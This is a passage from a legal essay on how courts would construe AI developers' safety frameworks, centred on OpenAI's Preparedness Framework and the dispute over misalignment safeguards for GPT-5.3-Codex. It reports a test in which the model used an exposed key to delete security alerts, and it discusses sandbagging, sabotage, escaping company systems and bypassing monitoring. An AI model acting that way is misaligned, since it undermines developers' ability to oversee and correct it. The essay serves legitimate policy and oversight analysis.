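Section 1654 applies only when the code's other rules leave a term uncertain. The US Supreme Court described California's rule in the same way in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). Frank Varela had sued Lamps Plus on behalf of some 1,300 employees after a hacker tricked a coworker into revealing their tax information. His employment contract sent disputes to arbitration but was unclear about group claims, so the Ninth Circuit read it against the company and allowed group arbitration. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, because federal arbitration law requires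 consent and contra proferentem applies only after a court has failed to determine what the parties intended.

Courts apply the rule most readily to insurance policies, because insurers usually write them without negotiating the wording. In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya reached the drug company Merck through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to over 40,000 of its machines. Merck estimated its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Its policies covered "all risks" of damage to property, including computer data, but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible, and most of the insurers denied coverage.

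In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court ruled for Merck in a dispute over $699 million of coverage. The remaining insurers had argued that "hostile" in the policy exclusion covers any act showing ill will or a desire to harm. The court held that the exclusion requires military action and does not cover an attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers, whoever was behind it. The judges cited the rule that ambiguity favours the policyholder but did not need it because they found the language plain. They also relied on the rules that courts read exclusions narrowly and that the insurer must prove an exclusion applies.

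The trial judge had also reasoned that Merck could expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare, because the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but left the wording almost unchanged for years. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants an old commitment to stop covering new kinds of models should change the wording rather than reinterpret it. However, a text does not have to name each new technology to cover it. The same New Jersey court had earlier applied a war exclusion to injuries from Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, although the policy did not mention herbicides.

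K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) called *Merck* the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. The insurers took the case to the New Jersey Supreme Court, but the parties settled in January 2024 before it ruled.

### Who loses a tie

In *Merck*, all the rules helped the policyholder, because the insurers had written the policies and had to prove that the exclusion applied. In a lawsuit over a safety framework, the rules conflict, because the developer wrote the words but the claimant has to prove the breach. The buyer in *Frigaliment* lost because it could not prove its meaning of "chicken", and a developer would argue that the Attorney General should lose for the same reason.

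How a court handles remaining doubt depends on what is uncertain. If security engineers are evenly divided over whether "hardened" covers any fully updated system, the Attorney General has not proved a trade usage. But their testimony still shows that many engineers use the word as he does, so his reading is reasonable. The court then has two reasonable meanings and a document that OpenAI alone wrote. Contra proferentem, the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter, is meant for this situation. *Frigaliment* was different because both sides negotiated the contract, and the word "chicken" came from the buyer's cables.

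Contra proferentem is a rule for choosing between meanings, so it cannot supply missing evidence about the model. If everyone agrees on what "hardened" means, but the tests do not show whether the model can break into hardened systems, the claimant loses.

The burden of proof would probably move to the developer if it relied on an exception. Under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and acknowledge the change publicly, which would be easy to check. Under section 500 of California's Evidence Code, a party generally has to prove the facts essential to the defence it asserts, so OpenAI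 would have to prove that it met these conditions, much as Merck's insurers had to prove that their exclusion applied.

When the meaning of a unilateral public pledge is in doubt, the rule that courts read ambiguous terms against the drafter should usually prevail over the claimant's burden of proving what the pledge means, because only the company could have improved the wording. A consumer claiming deception hardly needs this rule. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, a seller whose statement has two meanings to reasonable consumers is liable if one of them is false.

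OpenAI's best objection would come in a case for penalties under SB 53, because courts are reluctant to punish people who had no fair notice of what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had adopted a stricter policy on brief indecency only after the broadcasts. In that case the regulator had made the rule and changed it, whereas a developer would struggle to argue that it could not understand a threshold it wrote itself. A court might still consider an honest mistake about an unclear term when setting the penalty.

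### Reading by purpose

A judge would normally consider purpose before resorting to contra proferentem. Under section 202 of the *Restatement*, courts give the parties' principal purpose great weight if they can identify it. Under section 207, courts choosing among reasonable meanings generally prefer one that serves the public interest. This preference could help a claimant, since the main beneficiaries of a safety commitment are people who had no part in writing it.

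OpenAI makes the purpose of its thresholds fairly easy to find, because it lists an "associated risk of severe harm" beside each one. For the High biology threshold, the risk is that terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents become more likely and more frequent. If a model gave novices little help in making a pathogen but a great deal of help in spreading one, the word "create" in the threshold would favour OpenAI, but the stated risk would favour the claimant, because an attack requires releasing the agent as well as making it.

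Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept that its commitments should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also accept that this is particularly important because AI is developing so quickly. This rule would not bind a California court, but the court could give it some weight because OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with both SB 53 and the Code.

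Purpose does not always favour the stricter reading. OpenAI also states in the Preparedness Framework that it aims to deploy highly capable systems because of their benefits, and that its Safety Advisory Group will try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A judge who looked only at the safety purpose would ignore part of the text. A court can use purpose to choose between two meanings of "create", but not to decide whether "meaningful" help means that an extra 3 novices in 100 succeed or an extra 30.

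### When a court gives up on a term

Under section 33 of the *Restatement*, contract terms are definite enough if they give a court a basis for identifying a breach and choosing a remedy. New York's highest court called a finding of indefiniteness "at best a last resort" in *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry and Warren* (1989). A nursing home had an option to buy its premises at a price that the state health department would set under the applicable rules, and the owner argued that the price was too uncertain. The court enforced the option because the department could set a price without further agreement between the parties. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), it had refused to enforce a lease renewal because the rent was simply "to be agreed upon".

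English courts make a similar distinction. In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), a timber company bought Russian softwood "of fair specification" for the 1930 season, with an option on 100,000 standards, a unit of timber volume, for 1931. The option did not specify the kinds or sizes of timber. The House of Lords enforced it because the parties had already dealt with each other under the same agreement, and a court could use evidence from the trade to decide what a fair mixture was.

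In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords held that there was no contract because a payment term was too vague. The buyer had ordered a van on the understanding that he could pay the balance "on hire-purchase terms" over two years. Finance companies offered many kinds of hire-purchase agreement, with different deposits, instalments and rights to repossess, and nothing in the order or the parties' dealings showed which kind they meant.

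A developer that wanted to avoid being bound by its framework would rely on *Scammell* and on *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association* (1993). In *Ladas*, sales agents claimed that their employer had promised to keep their pay on a par with that of other insurers' agents. The California Court of Appeal found no enforceable promise, reasoning that a vague undertaking to consider what other companies paid gave a court no formula for deciding what the agents should have earned. A commitment to "take account of industry best practice" on safety would probably fail for the same reason.

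Most framework commitments are more definite than that. A claim under SB 53 also does not depend on a contract. A developer that argued that its own threshold was meaningless would come close to admitting that it had breached the act in a different way.

### How "reasonable" became a number

*Microsoft v. Motorola*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2015, is the best example of a court giving a vague public promise a precise meaning. Motorola owned patents needed for the Wi-Fi and H.264 video standards. It had promised the organisations behind those standards that it would license the patents to anyone on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. In October 2010, it made two demands of Microsoft, one for each set of patents, and each for 2.25% of the price of every product that used them. Together, the demands came to $9 on a $200 Xbox. Microsoft sued for breach of the promise, which it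 could enforce because the promise was meant to benefit companies like it.

Judge James Robart, sitting without a jury in Seattle, worked out what the parties would have agreed to if they had negotiated with the purpose of the promise in mind. That purpose was to get the standards widely adopted and to stop patent owners from charging extra once everyone depended on the standards. He then looked for comparable prices.

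For the video patents, he started from a patent pool, in which many owners license their patents together. Motorola would have received about 0.185 cents per unit from the pool. Pool members also gain access to each other's technology, which he valued at twice the royalty, or 0.370 cents, bringing the total to 0.555 cents. For the Wi-Fi patents, he averaged three indicators to reach 3.471 cents: 6.114 cents from another pool, 3.5 cents from a chip maker's licensing practice, and 0.8 cents from a consultant's valuation.

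| Patents | Motorola's demand on a $200 Xbox | Judge Robart's rate | His range of reasonable rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 cents | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 3.471 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |

Motorola had asked for more than 200 times the combined rate. A jury later found that Motorola had breached its duty of good faith and awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both the rates and the verdict.

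Judge Robart stated the rate to three decimal places, but it depended on how he chose to value membership of a pool and which comparisons he included, and another judge could have reached a different figure. Motorola's demand, however, was so far above both ranges that the exact rate hardly mattered to whether it was reasonable. A claimant against an AI developer could similarly try asking the court to find the outer limits of a term and showing that the developer was well outside them. Comparisons as good as Judge Robart's would be hard to find, since no market sets a price for an "acceptable" risk of a pandemic.

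### Why patent law is stricter

In *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a patent claim is invalid unless skilled readers can tell from it "with reasonable certainty" what the invention covers. The claim concerned a heart-rate monitor on exercise machines with two electrodes "in spaced relationship" under each hand. The Federal Circuit then reconsidered the case and upheld the claim, even though it gave no distance between the electrodes. Both electrodes had to fit under one hand, they could not be so close that they acted as one, and an engineer could test whether a particular spacing worked.

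Courts are more likely to find a claim indefinite when several measures exist and the patent does not specify one. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Teva*, the Federal Circuit held in June 2015 that "molecular weight" was indefinite. Teva had weakened its case by telling the Patent Office, in applications for related patents, first that the phrase meant one kind of average and later that it meant the peak value.

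Two months later, *Dow Chemical v. Nova Chemicals* reached the same result for a patent on a plastic with a "slope of strain hardening" of at least 1.3. To find the slope, a laboratory stretches a sample and plots the force against the stretch. The plot is curved, so the slope depends on where and how the laboratory measures it. Skilled people had three methods, and Dow's expert used a fourth. The methods could give different results for the same plastic, and the patent did not specify which to use.

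Many AI thresholds would fail that test, but a court should be slow to apply it to them. In *Teva* and *Dow*, the company that wrote the unclear words lost its patent rights, but if a court refused to enforce an unclear safety commitment, the company that wrote it would escape its obligation. Patent law is strict partly because competitors need to know what they may lawfully make, whereas a developer can clarify its own threshold at any time.

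### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has many of these problems. It covers a model capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", which OpenAI defines as either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the faster pace is "just 4 weeks". Reaching this threshold, like any Critical threshold, triggers the duty to halt development.

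How the time limit applies depends on which dates count. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025, a day after the date on the Preparedness Framework.

| Counting from | Counting to | Days | One-fifth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of o1-preview | Announcement of o3 | 99 | 19.8 days, or about 2.8 weeks |
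| Release of o1 | Release of o3 | 132 | 26.4 days, or about 3.8 weeks |
| Release of o1-preview | Release of o3 | 216 | 43.2 days, or about 6.2 weeks |
| Release of o1 | Announcement of o3 | 15 | 3 days |

Suppose OpenAI's models produced a new generation every 25 days for five months. That would be fast enough if the limit is 3.8 or 4 weeks, but not if it is 2.8 weeks. OpenAI could argue for 2.8 weeks because the definition refers to progress "in 2024", and o3 did not come out until 2025. The claimant would reply that OpenAI itself wrote "4 weeks". Four weeks is one-fifth of 140 days, which is close to the 132 days between the two full releases and far from the 99 days that would give a limit of 2.8 weeks.

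The claimant should win this point. A court would prefer a reading that makes OpenAI's own example roughly correct, and contra proferentem would lead to the same result if any doubt remained. If each generation took 29 days, the claimant would have a harder time. She would need either evidence like Hurst's, that people in the field treat such a figure as four weeks, or an argument that "e.g." makes "four weeks" approximate.

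"Generational model improvement" is a more serious problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI does not give a working definition of the phrase, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. The post also argues that the available measures are imprecise. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of the pace of efficiency gains in pre-training, the first stage of training a model, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold acceleration is larger than that threefold spread, so an expert might still detect a clear acceleration of that size. But the post adds that recent gains have come mostly from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

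Under *Dow*, that would probably make the definition indefinite. One expert might compare models by their scores on mathematics problems and another by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and the two could easily disagree about whether a new model was as big an improvement as o3 was over o1. A contract court would be more likely to follow *Hillas*. Both o1 and o3 are real models with published results, so experts could use them as a reference for comparison, much as timber traders could recognise a fair specification. If each new model improved on the last by more than o3 improved on o1 on every major test, the court would not need to choose between tests. If the tests disagreed, the claimant would probably lose for lack of proof, but the threshold would remain enforceable in clearer cases.

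OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed that developers base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI has also published its own models' progress on that measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, perplexity could miss much of the improvement that OpenAI chose as its example. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures, so a claimant would want the underlying data before relying on them.

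"Several months" is vague in borderline cases, but a judge could apply it, since in ordinary English six months counts as several and two does not. The LessWrong post takes six as a charitable reading and calculates that OpenAI would make roughly three years of progress before the threshold was reached. It argues that this is too late, and that Anthropic used a twofold acceleration where OpenAI chose fivefold. These may be good reasons for OpenAI to lower its threshold, but another company's greater caution would not allow a court to read "1/5th" as "half".

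OpenAI might also argue that the threshold requires "fully automated" research, so it cannot apply while people still direct some of the work. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". If OpenAI's models were by then producing a generational improvement every four weeks, with a few human researchers still choosing the projects, the definition would favour the claimant. Under that definition, the fivefold acceleration counts as one form of fully automated research, whether or not people are still involved. The stated risk that AI progress would outrun OpenAI's ability to oversee it also supports her, because it could arise with a few people still in charge.

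The LessWrong post proposes a numerical threshold instead, under which OpenAI would halt when METR's 50% time horizon reached two months. This would remove most doubt about what the threshold means, but the measurement would still be in doubt, because two months is about 330 working hours and METR did not trust even the 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

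*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, says that OpenAI's standard for safeguards "doesn't really say anything". Safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the commentary points out would be the right test for any dangerous model. The standard doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The criticism is fair, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" may still be enforceable. When OpenAI published the current version, it promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would therefore struggle to argue in court that the words required nothing.

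"Sufficiently minimize" more likely means reducing the risk to an adequate level than reducing it as far as possible. A claimant might argue for the stricter reading because of the word "minimize", but that reading ignores "sufficiently", and OpenAI writes "sufficiently reduce" instead in a passage about starting work on safeguards early. What is adequate depends on the model and its users. OpenAI acknowledged this in November 2026 when it wrote that it checks, at each stage of development, whether protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

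The best evidence of an adequate level would be OpenAI's own process. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to identifying a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. The results go in a Safeguards Report, along with the ways severe harm could happen, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs this report against the model's level of capability and the baseline risk from other companies' models.

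OpenAI's later practice could serve as a comparison, much as the patent pools did in *Microsoft*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and tool-based evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI expects reviewers to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. It would need a good explanation for leaving a later model of similar ability without such monitoring. The new rules would be less useful as evidence against OpenAI for its conduct before August, because section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars using precautions taken after an event to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with that event.

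Suppose OpenAI decided before a release that a filter had to block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If the filter blocked only 92% in the final tests and OpenAI released the model without adding another safeguard, a court could find that OpenAI had not "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and the court would not need to define that phrase to do so. If the filter blocked 99.3% but the claimant's expert thought that only 99.9% was safe enough, the claimant would probably lose unless she could show that no competent developer would have accepted 99%.

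## Worked example: the safeguards clause for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, and for the first time treated a new model as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The two sides disagree about whether a condition OpenAI wrote in one column of a table also limits the next column.

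### The accusation and OpenAI's answer

According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The company therefore added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for customers who often use the riskier functions.

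Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop the model itself from acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI monitored internal use of its Codex models, but did not check actions in real time. It admitted in the system card that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. Its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

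*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The spokesperson also said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

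Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's findings.

California's Attorney General is not known to have taken any action over the release. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month, The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that the office was expanding its AI expertise and had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products.

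The subpoena that the California Attorney General's Office announced in the autumn concerned the July breach at Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but its opening paragraphs don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta could try to add the model's February release later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 would arguably be one.

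### Where the condition appears

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out each threshold in a table, with one column for the capability, one for the associated risk and one for the safeguards. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Four passages bear on what OpenAI must then do about misalignment:

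| Part of the framework | What OpenAI wrote there | Mention of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, risk column | Models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | Yes, the sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | None |
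| Section 2.3, entry for long-range autonomy | Require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Only as the heading of the entry |
| Appendix C.2 | Five claims that can show the safeguards against misalignment are good enough | Yes, "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the five claims |

Section 2.3 covers "research categories", which are abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with thresholds. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes deceiving people when the attack requires it.

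### The best argument for OpenAI

The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should correspond to a risk in the column beside it. Two risks are listed for High cybersecurity. One is that attackers will automate and scale up existing kinds of attack, which the safeguards against misuse address. The other is that a model inside OpenAI will get around the company's own controls. OpenAI described that risk as arising together with long-range autonomy, so a model without that autonomy doesn't pose the risk or need the safeguard against it.

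Other parts of the framework fit this reading. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize "the associated risk", and OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the risk could arise in the particular deployment.

OpenAI can also cite section 2.3, which lists the misalignment report as a response to long-range autonomy. The entry could mean that OpenAI requires a report when a High model also has this autonomy. At least one neighbouring entry works this way. The response to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, is to test in a way that overcomes it or to assume a higher score, and neither is needed for a model that never sandbags. OpenAI calls these responses "potential" and says it will set safeguard milestones for internal deployment as the category matures, which suggests it had not set them yet.

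### The best argument for the Midas Project

OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column. The safeguards against misuse apply "for external deployment", and the safeguards against misalignment apply "for large-scale internal deployment". If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a further condition, it could have added that in a few words. Judge Leal reasoned this way in *Vizio* when she refused to read a duty into a licence whose author could easily have written one. The argument is stronger here because OpenAI wrote the text itself.

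On this reading, the sentence in the risk column explains why OpenAI adopted the rule, and a rule can be broader than the reason for it. A factory may ban smoking because a spark and a gas leak together could cause an explosion. The ban still applies on days without a leak, because nobody can be sure in advance that there isn't one. OpenAI had a similar reason to make its rule broad. By its own account, it has tests for cybersecurity but no robust test for long-range autonomy.

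Appendix C.2 is the best evidence for the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI writes there that it can meet the High standard against misalignment by showing that a model lacks autonomous capability, and it suggests an evaluation of long-range autonomy as evidence. Under the Midas Project's reading, this is one of several ways to satisfy the requirement. But if OpenAI's reading is right, a model without long-range autonomy never needs the safeguards, so this option would have almost no use. It is unlikely to be meant for the other High thresholds, because neither the biology row nor the self-improvement row requires safeguards against misalignment. Courts generally avoid a reading that makes part of a document pointless.

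OpenAI could correctly reply that the appendix is only illustrative, but it would still have to explain why the example makes no sense on OpenAI's own reading. It could also say that the claim is meant for models with some autonomy, but too little for a particular attack. However, the appendix refers to autonomy "as described in the threat model (Section 2.3)", which is the same ability that OpenAI treats as the condition.

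The appendix also answers the objection that the stricter reading would burden OpenAI even when a model is harmless. If a model plainly could not act alone, OpenAI would run the evaluation, record the result in a report and carry on. In practice, the two readings differ mostly in who has to provide evidence. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needs evidence that the model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company, whereas under OpenAI's reading, anyone alleging a breach has to prove that the model had autonomy.

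Section 2.3 helps the Midas Project less than it first appears to. Taken literally, it requires a misalignment report for any model that is High in any tracked category. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so the report would have been due even if the model had no cybersecurity skills. The note about OpenAI's intended meaning does not address this. The entry for models that undermine safeguards refers to a "discovered" capability or propensity, a word that does not appear in the entry for autonomy.

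But the literal reading would have required a report for every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If OpenAI's records showed that it never wrote these reports, that consistent practice would support its reading, but only weakly, because outsiders do not see internal reports and could not have objected. The literal wording of section 2.3 and OpenAI's argument from the neighbouring entries are close to evenly balanced.

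### The document and the reader

OpenAI released the model before it published the Frontier Governance Framework, so the Preparedness Framework probably governs an SB 53 claim. Version 2 was the only version in force. In the statements Nolan reports, OpenAI defended its compliance with the Preparedness Framework and did not claim that another document governed.

An SB 53 court would probably read the framework as an informed outsider would. The AI Lab Watch commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a little evidence of how such a person read it before the dispute. It notes that version 2 "prominently includes risks from misalignment during internal deployment", so at least one careful reader had noticed this part of the framework when nobody had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. The remark does not show whether that reader thought the safeguards were conditional. Mowshowitz, Adler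 and Calvin gave their opinions after the accusation, and under *Marx* they could not testify about what the clause legally requires.

### What the definitions leave open

Even on the stricter reading, the Attorney General would have to prove two more things. One is that the model was High. OpenAI's duty covers systems that "reach" High, but OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution. It says good results on its three tests are necessary but not sufficient for the rating.

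OpenAI did not use this argument in its published defence, and using it now would be awkward. In the system card, it said that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards" and called those safeguards "a necessary precaution". A court could reasonably treat this as a finding that the threshold applied. But it would have a policy reason to hesitate, because developers might stop taking precautions if each one created a legal duty.

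The Attorney General would also have to prove "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define. OpenAI describes a monitoring system that covers all internal Codex use through its standard tools, and it names GPT-5.3-Codex as an internally deployed model. Usage logs would show how many employees used the model and when. Internal use in December would not count because SB 53 took effect in January. The duty depends on internal use, so the public release on 5 February is not itself the breach.

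Trade usage adds little. "Misalignment" has a fairly settled meaning among AI researchers, and neither side disputes it. "Long-range autonomy" is a category that OpenAI created and defined itself. Whether the words in the risk column limit the safeguards column is a question about how to read a table, which a judge can answer without evidence of trade usage.

### What experts could say about autonomy

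Expert evidence would matter a good deal if the court adopted OpenAI's reading, because the outcome would then depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. It would also matter under the stricter reading if OpenAI argued that the model's lack of autonomy satisfied the requirement.

OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. TerminalBench measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI did not publish a threshold score for long-range autonomy on that test, so an outside expert could not check whether the model fell below it.

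An expert for the Attorney General could find much of her evidence in the same system card. In exercises that simulated attacks on a company network, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log that OpenAI's engineers had exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

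OpenAI's expert would point out that a scenario counted as a success if the model managed it once in 16 attempts, which is far from reliable. The simulated networks were also tidier than real ones and had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The model solved none of the separate multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security company. In Irregular's other challenges, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and a model that asks for hints is not acting without human direction.

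Both experts would have reasonable arguments, and a court might well conclude that nobody knew whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework makes that uncertainty worse for OpenAI, because OpenAI writes there that it treats any one-time test of a model's capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Under that approach, a strong result on a proxy test can show that a model has some autonomy, but a weak result cannot show that it has none.

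Apollo Research raised a similar concern after testing the model for deception and sabotage. It found the model better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that this might weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm. Apollo's tests were short and simplified, so they do not prove long-range autonomy either.

### How far to trust OpenAI's own finding

A court would decide for itself whether autonomy is a condition. It would probably give some weight to the finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, because the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed it, but only if the finding was honest and rational.

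The weak point is that OpenAI seems to have used different standards of proof for two closely related abilities. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. Fully automating an operation against a hardened target usually means carrying out a long sequence of actions without human direction, which is nearly OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. Yet OpenAI treated the model as lacking that autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

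The inconsistency may have an explanation. OpenAI's definition of autonomy includes social engineering where needed, and a model could reach High by finding vulnerabilities without being able to run a whole attack. But OpenAI said it could not rule out either route to High. A court would check the Safety Advisory Group's records for a reason that doubt led to caution about one ability and not the other. If the group never discussed it, the finding would look much less rational.

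The records should also show when OpenAI first noticed the ambiguity. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It therefore had at least two months to read and amend the clause. If employees had always understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy, their earlier drafts and messages would support OpenAI's account. Evidence that they had planned for the safeguards until January, and found the narrower reading only when the safeguards were not ready, would damage that account.

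### The "intended meaning" note and the tie-breakers

Courts give little weight to a private intention, and OpenAI published its intention on the day it needed it. That is better than waiting for a lawsuit, and the note came out before the Midas Project's accusation. But OpenAI already knew by then that the ordinary reading of its framework might put it in breach.

OpenAI also admitted in the note that its wording could lead readers to think the safeguards applied whether or not a model had autonomy. It would therefore find it hard to argue in court that this stricter reading is unreasonable. If both readings are reasonable, contra proferentem favours the stricter one, because OpenAI alone wrote the words.

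OpenAI might argue instead that the note was a published amendment, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the act sets a low floor because a company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary. But OpenAI presented the note as explaining what the text already meant, and promised to be more explicit in future versions. Calling it an amendment would come close to conceding that the earlier text required the safeguards, and would not help OpenAI defend internal use before the note appeared.

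The framework's purpose mildly supports the same reading as contra proferentem. The framework exists to control risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure well, and OpenAI's reading would make a safeguard depend on the ability the company was least able to measure. OpenAI's stated aim of avoiding needless disruption supports its reading only slightly, because a short report showing that a model lacks autonomy would disrupt little work.

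The Midas Project's reading is stronger, mainly because of the safeguards column and Appendix C.2. As a rough estimate, there is about a 75% chance that a court would adopt it. Most of the doubt comes from the table's layout, which gives OpenAI a respectable argument that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. The Attorney General's chance of winning the whole case is lower, perhaps about 50%, because he would also have to prove large-scale internal use and persuade the court that a precautionary High rating was enough.

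### SB 53 and contract claims

If the Attorney General sued OpenAI for failing to comply with its framework, an honest misreading would not be a defence, though it might reduce the penalty. On the stricter reading, OpenAI needed safeguards that met the High standard, and its own description of its monitoring suggests it did not have them. Its best remaining defence would be that the proxy tests showed a lack of autonomy. That would probably fail, because Appendix C.2 calls for evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously", and OpenAI had merely found no evidence that it could.

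A claim that OpenAI made a false statement about its compliance would be much weaker. Its statement that it was activating the associated safeguards would be inaccurate on the stricter reading, but OpenAI could rely on the act's exemption for honest and reasonable statements. OpenAI disclosed the ambiguity, the limits of its monitoring and its reliance on proxies in the same document, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide a breach. OpenAI's reading was also reasonable, even if a court would probably reject it. The exemption should protect OpenAI unless internal messages showed that the people responsible did not believe what they wrote.

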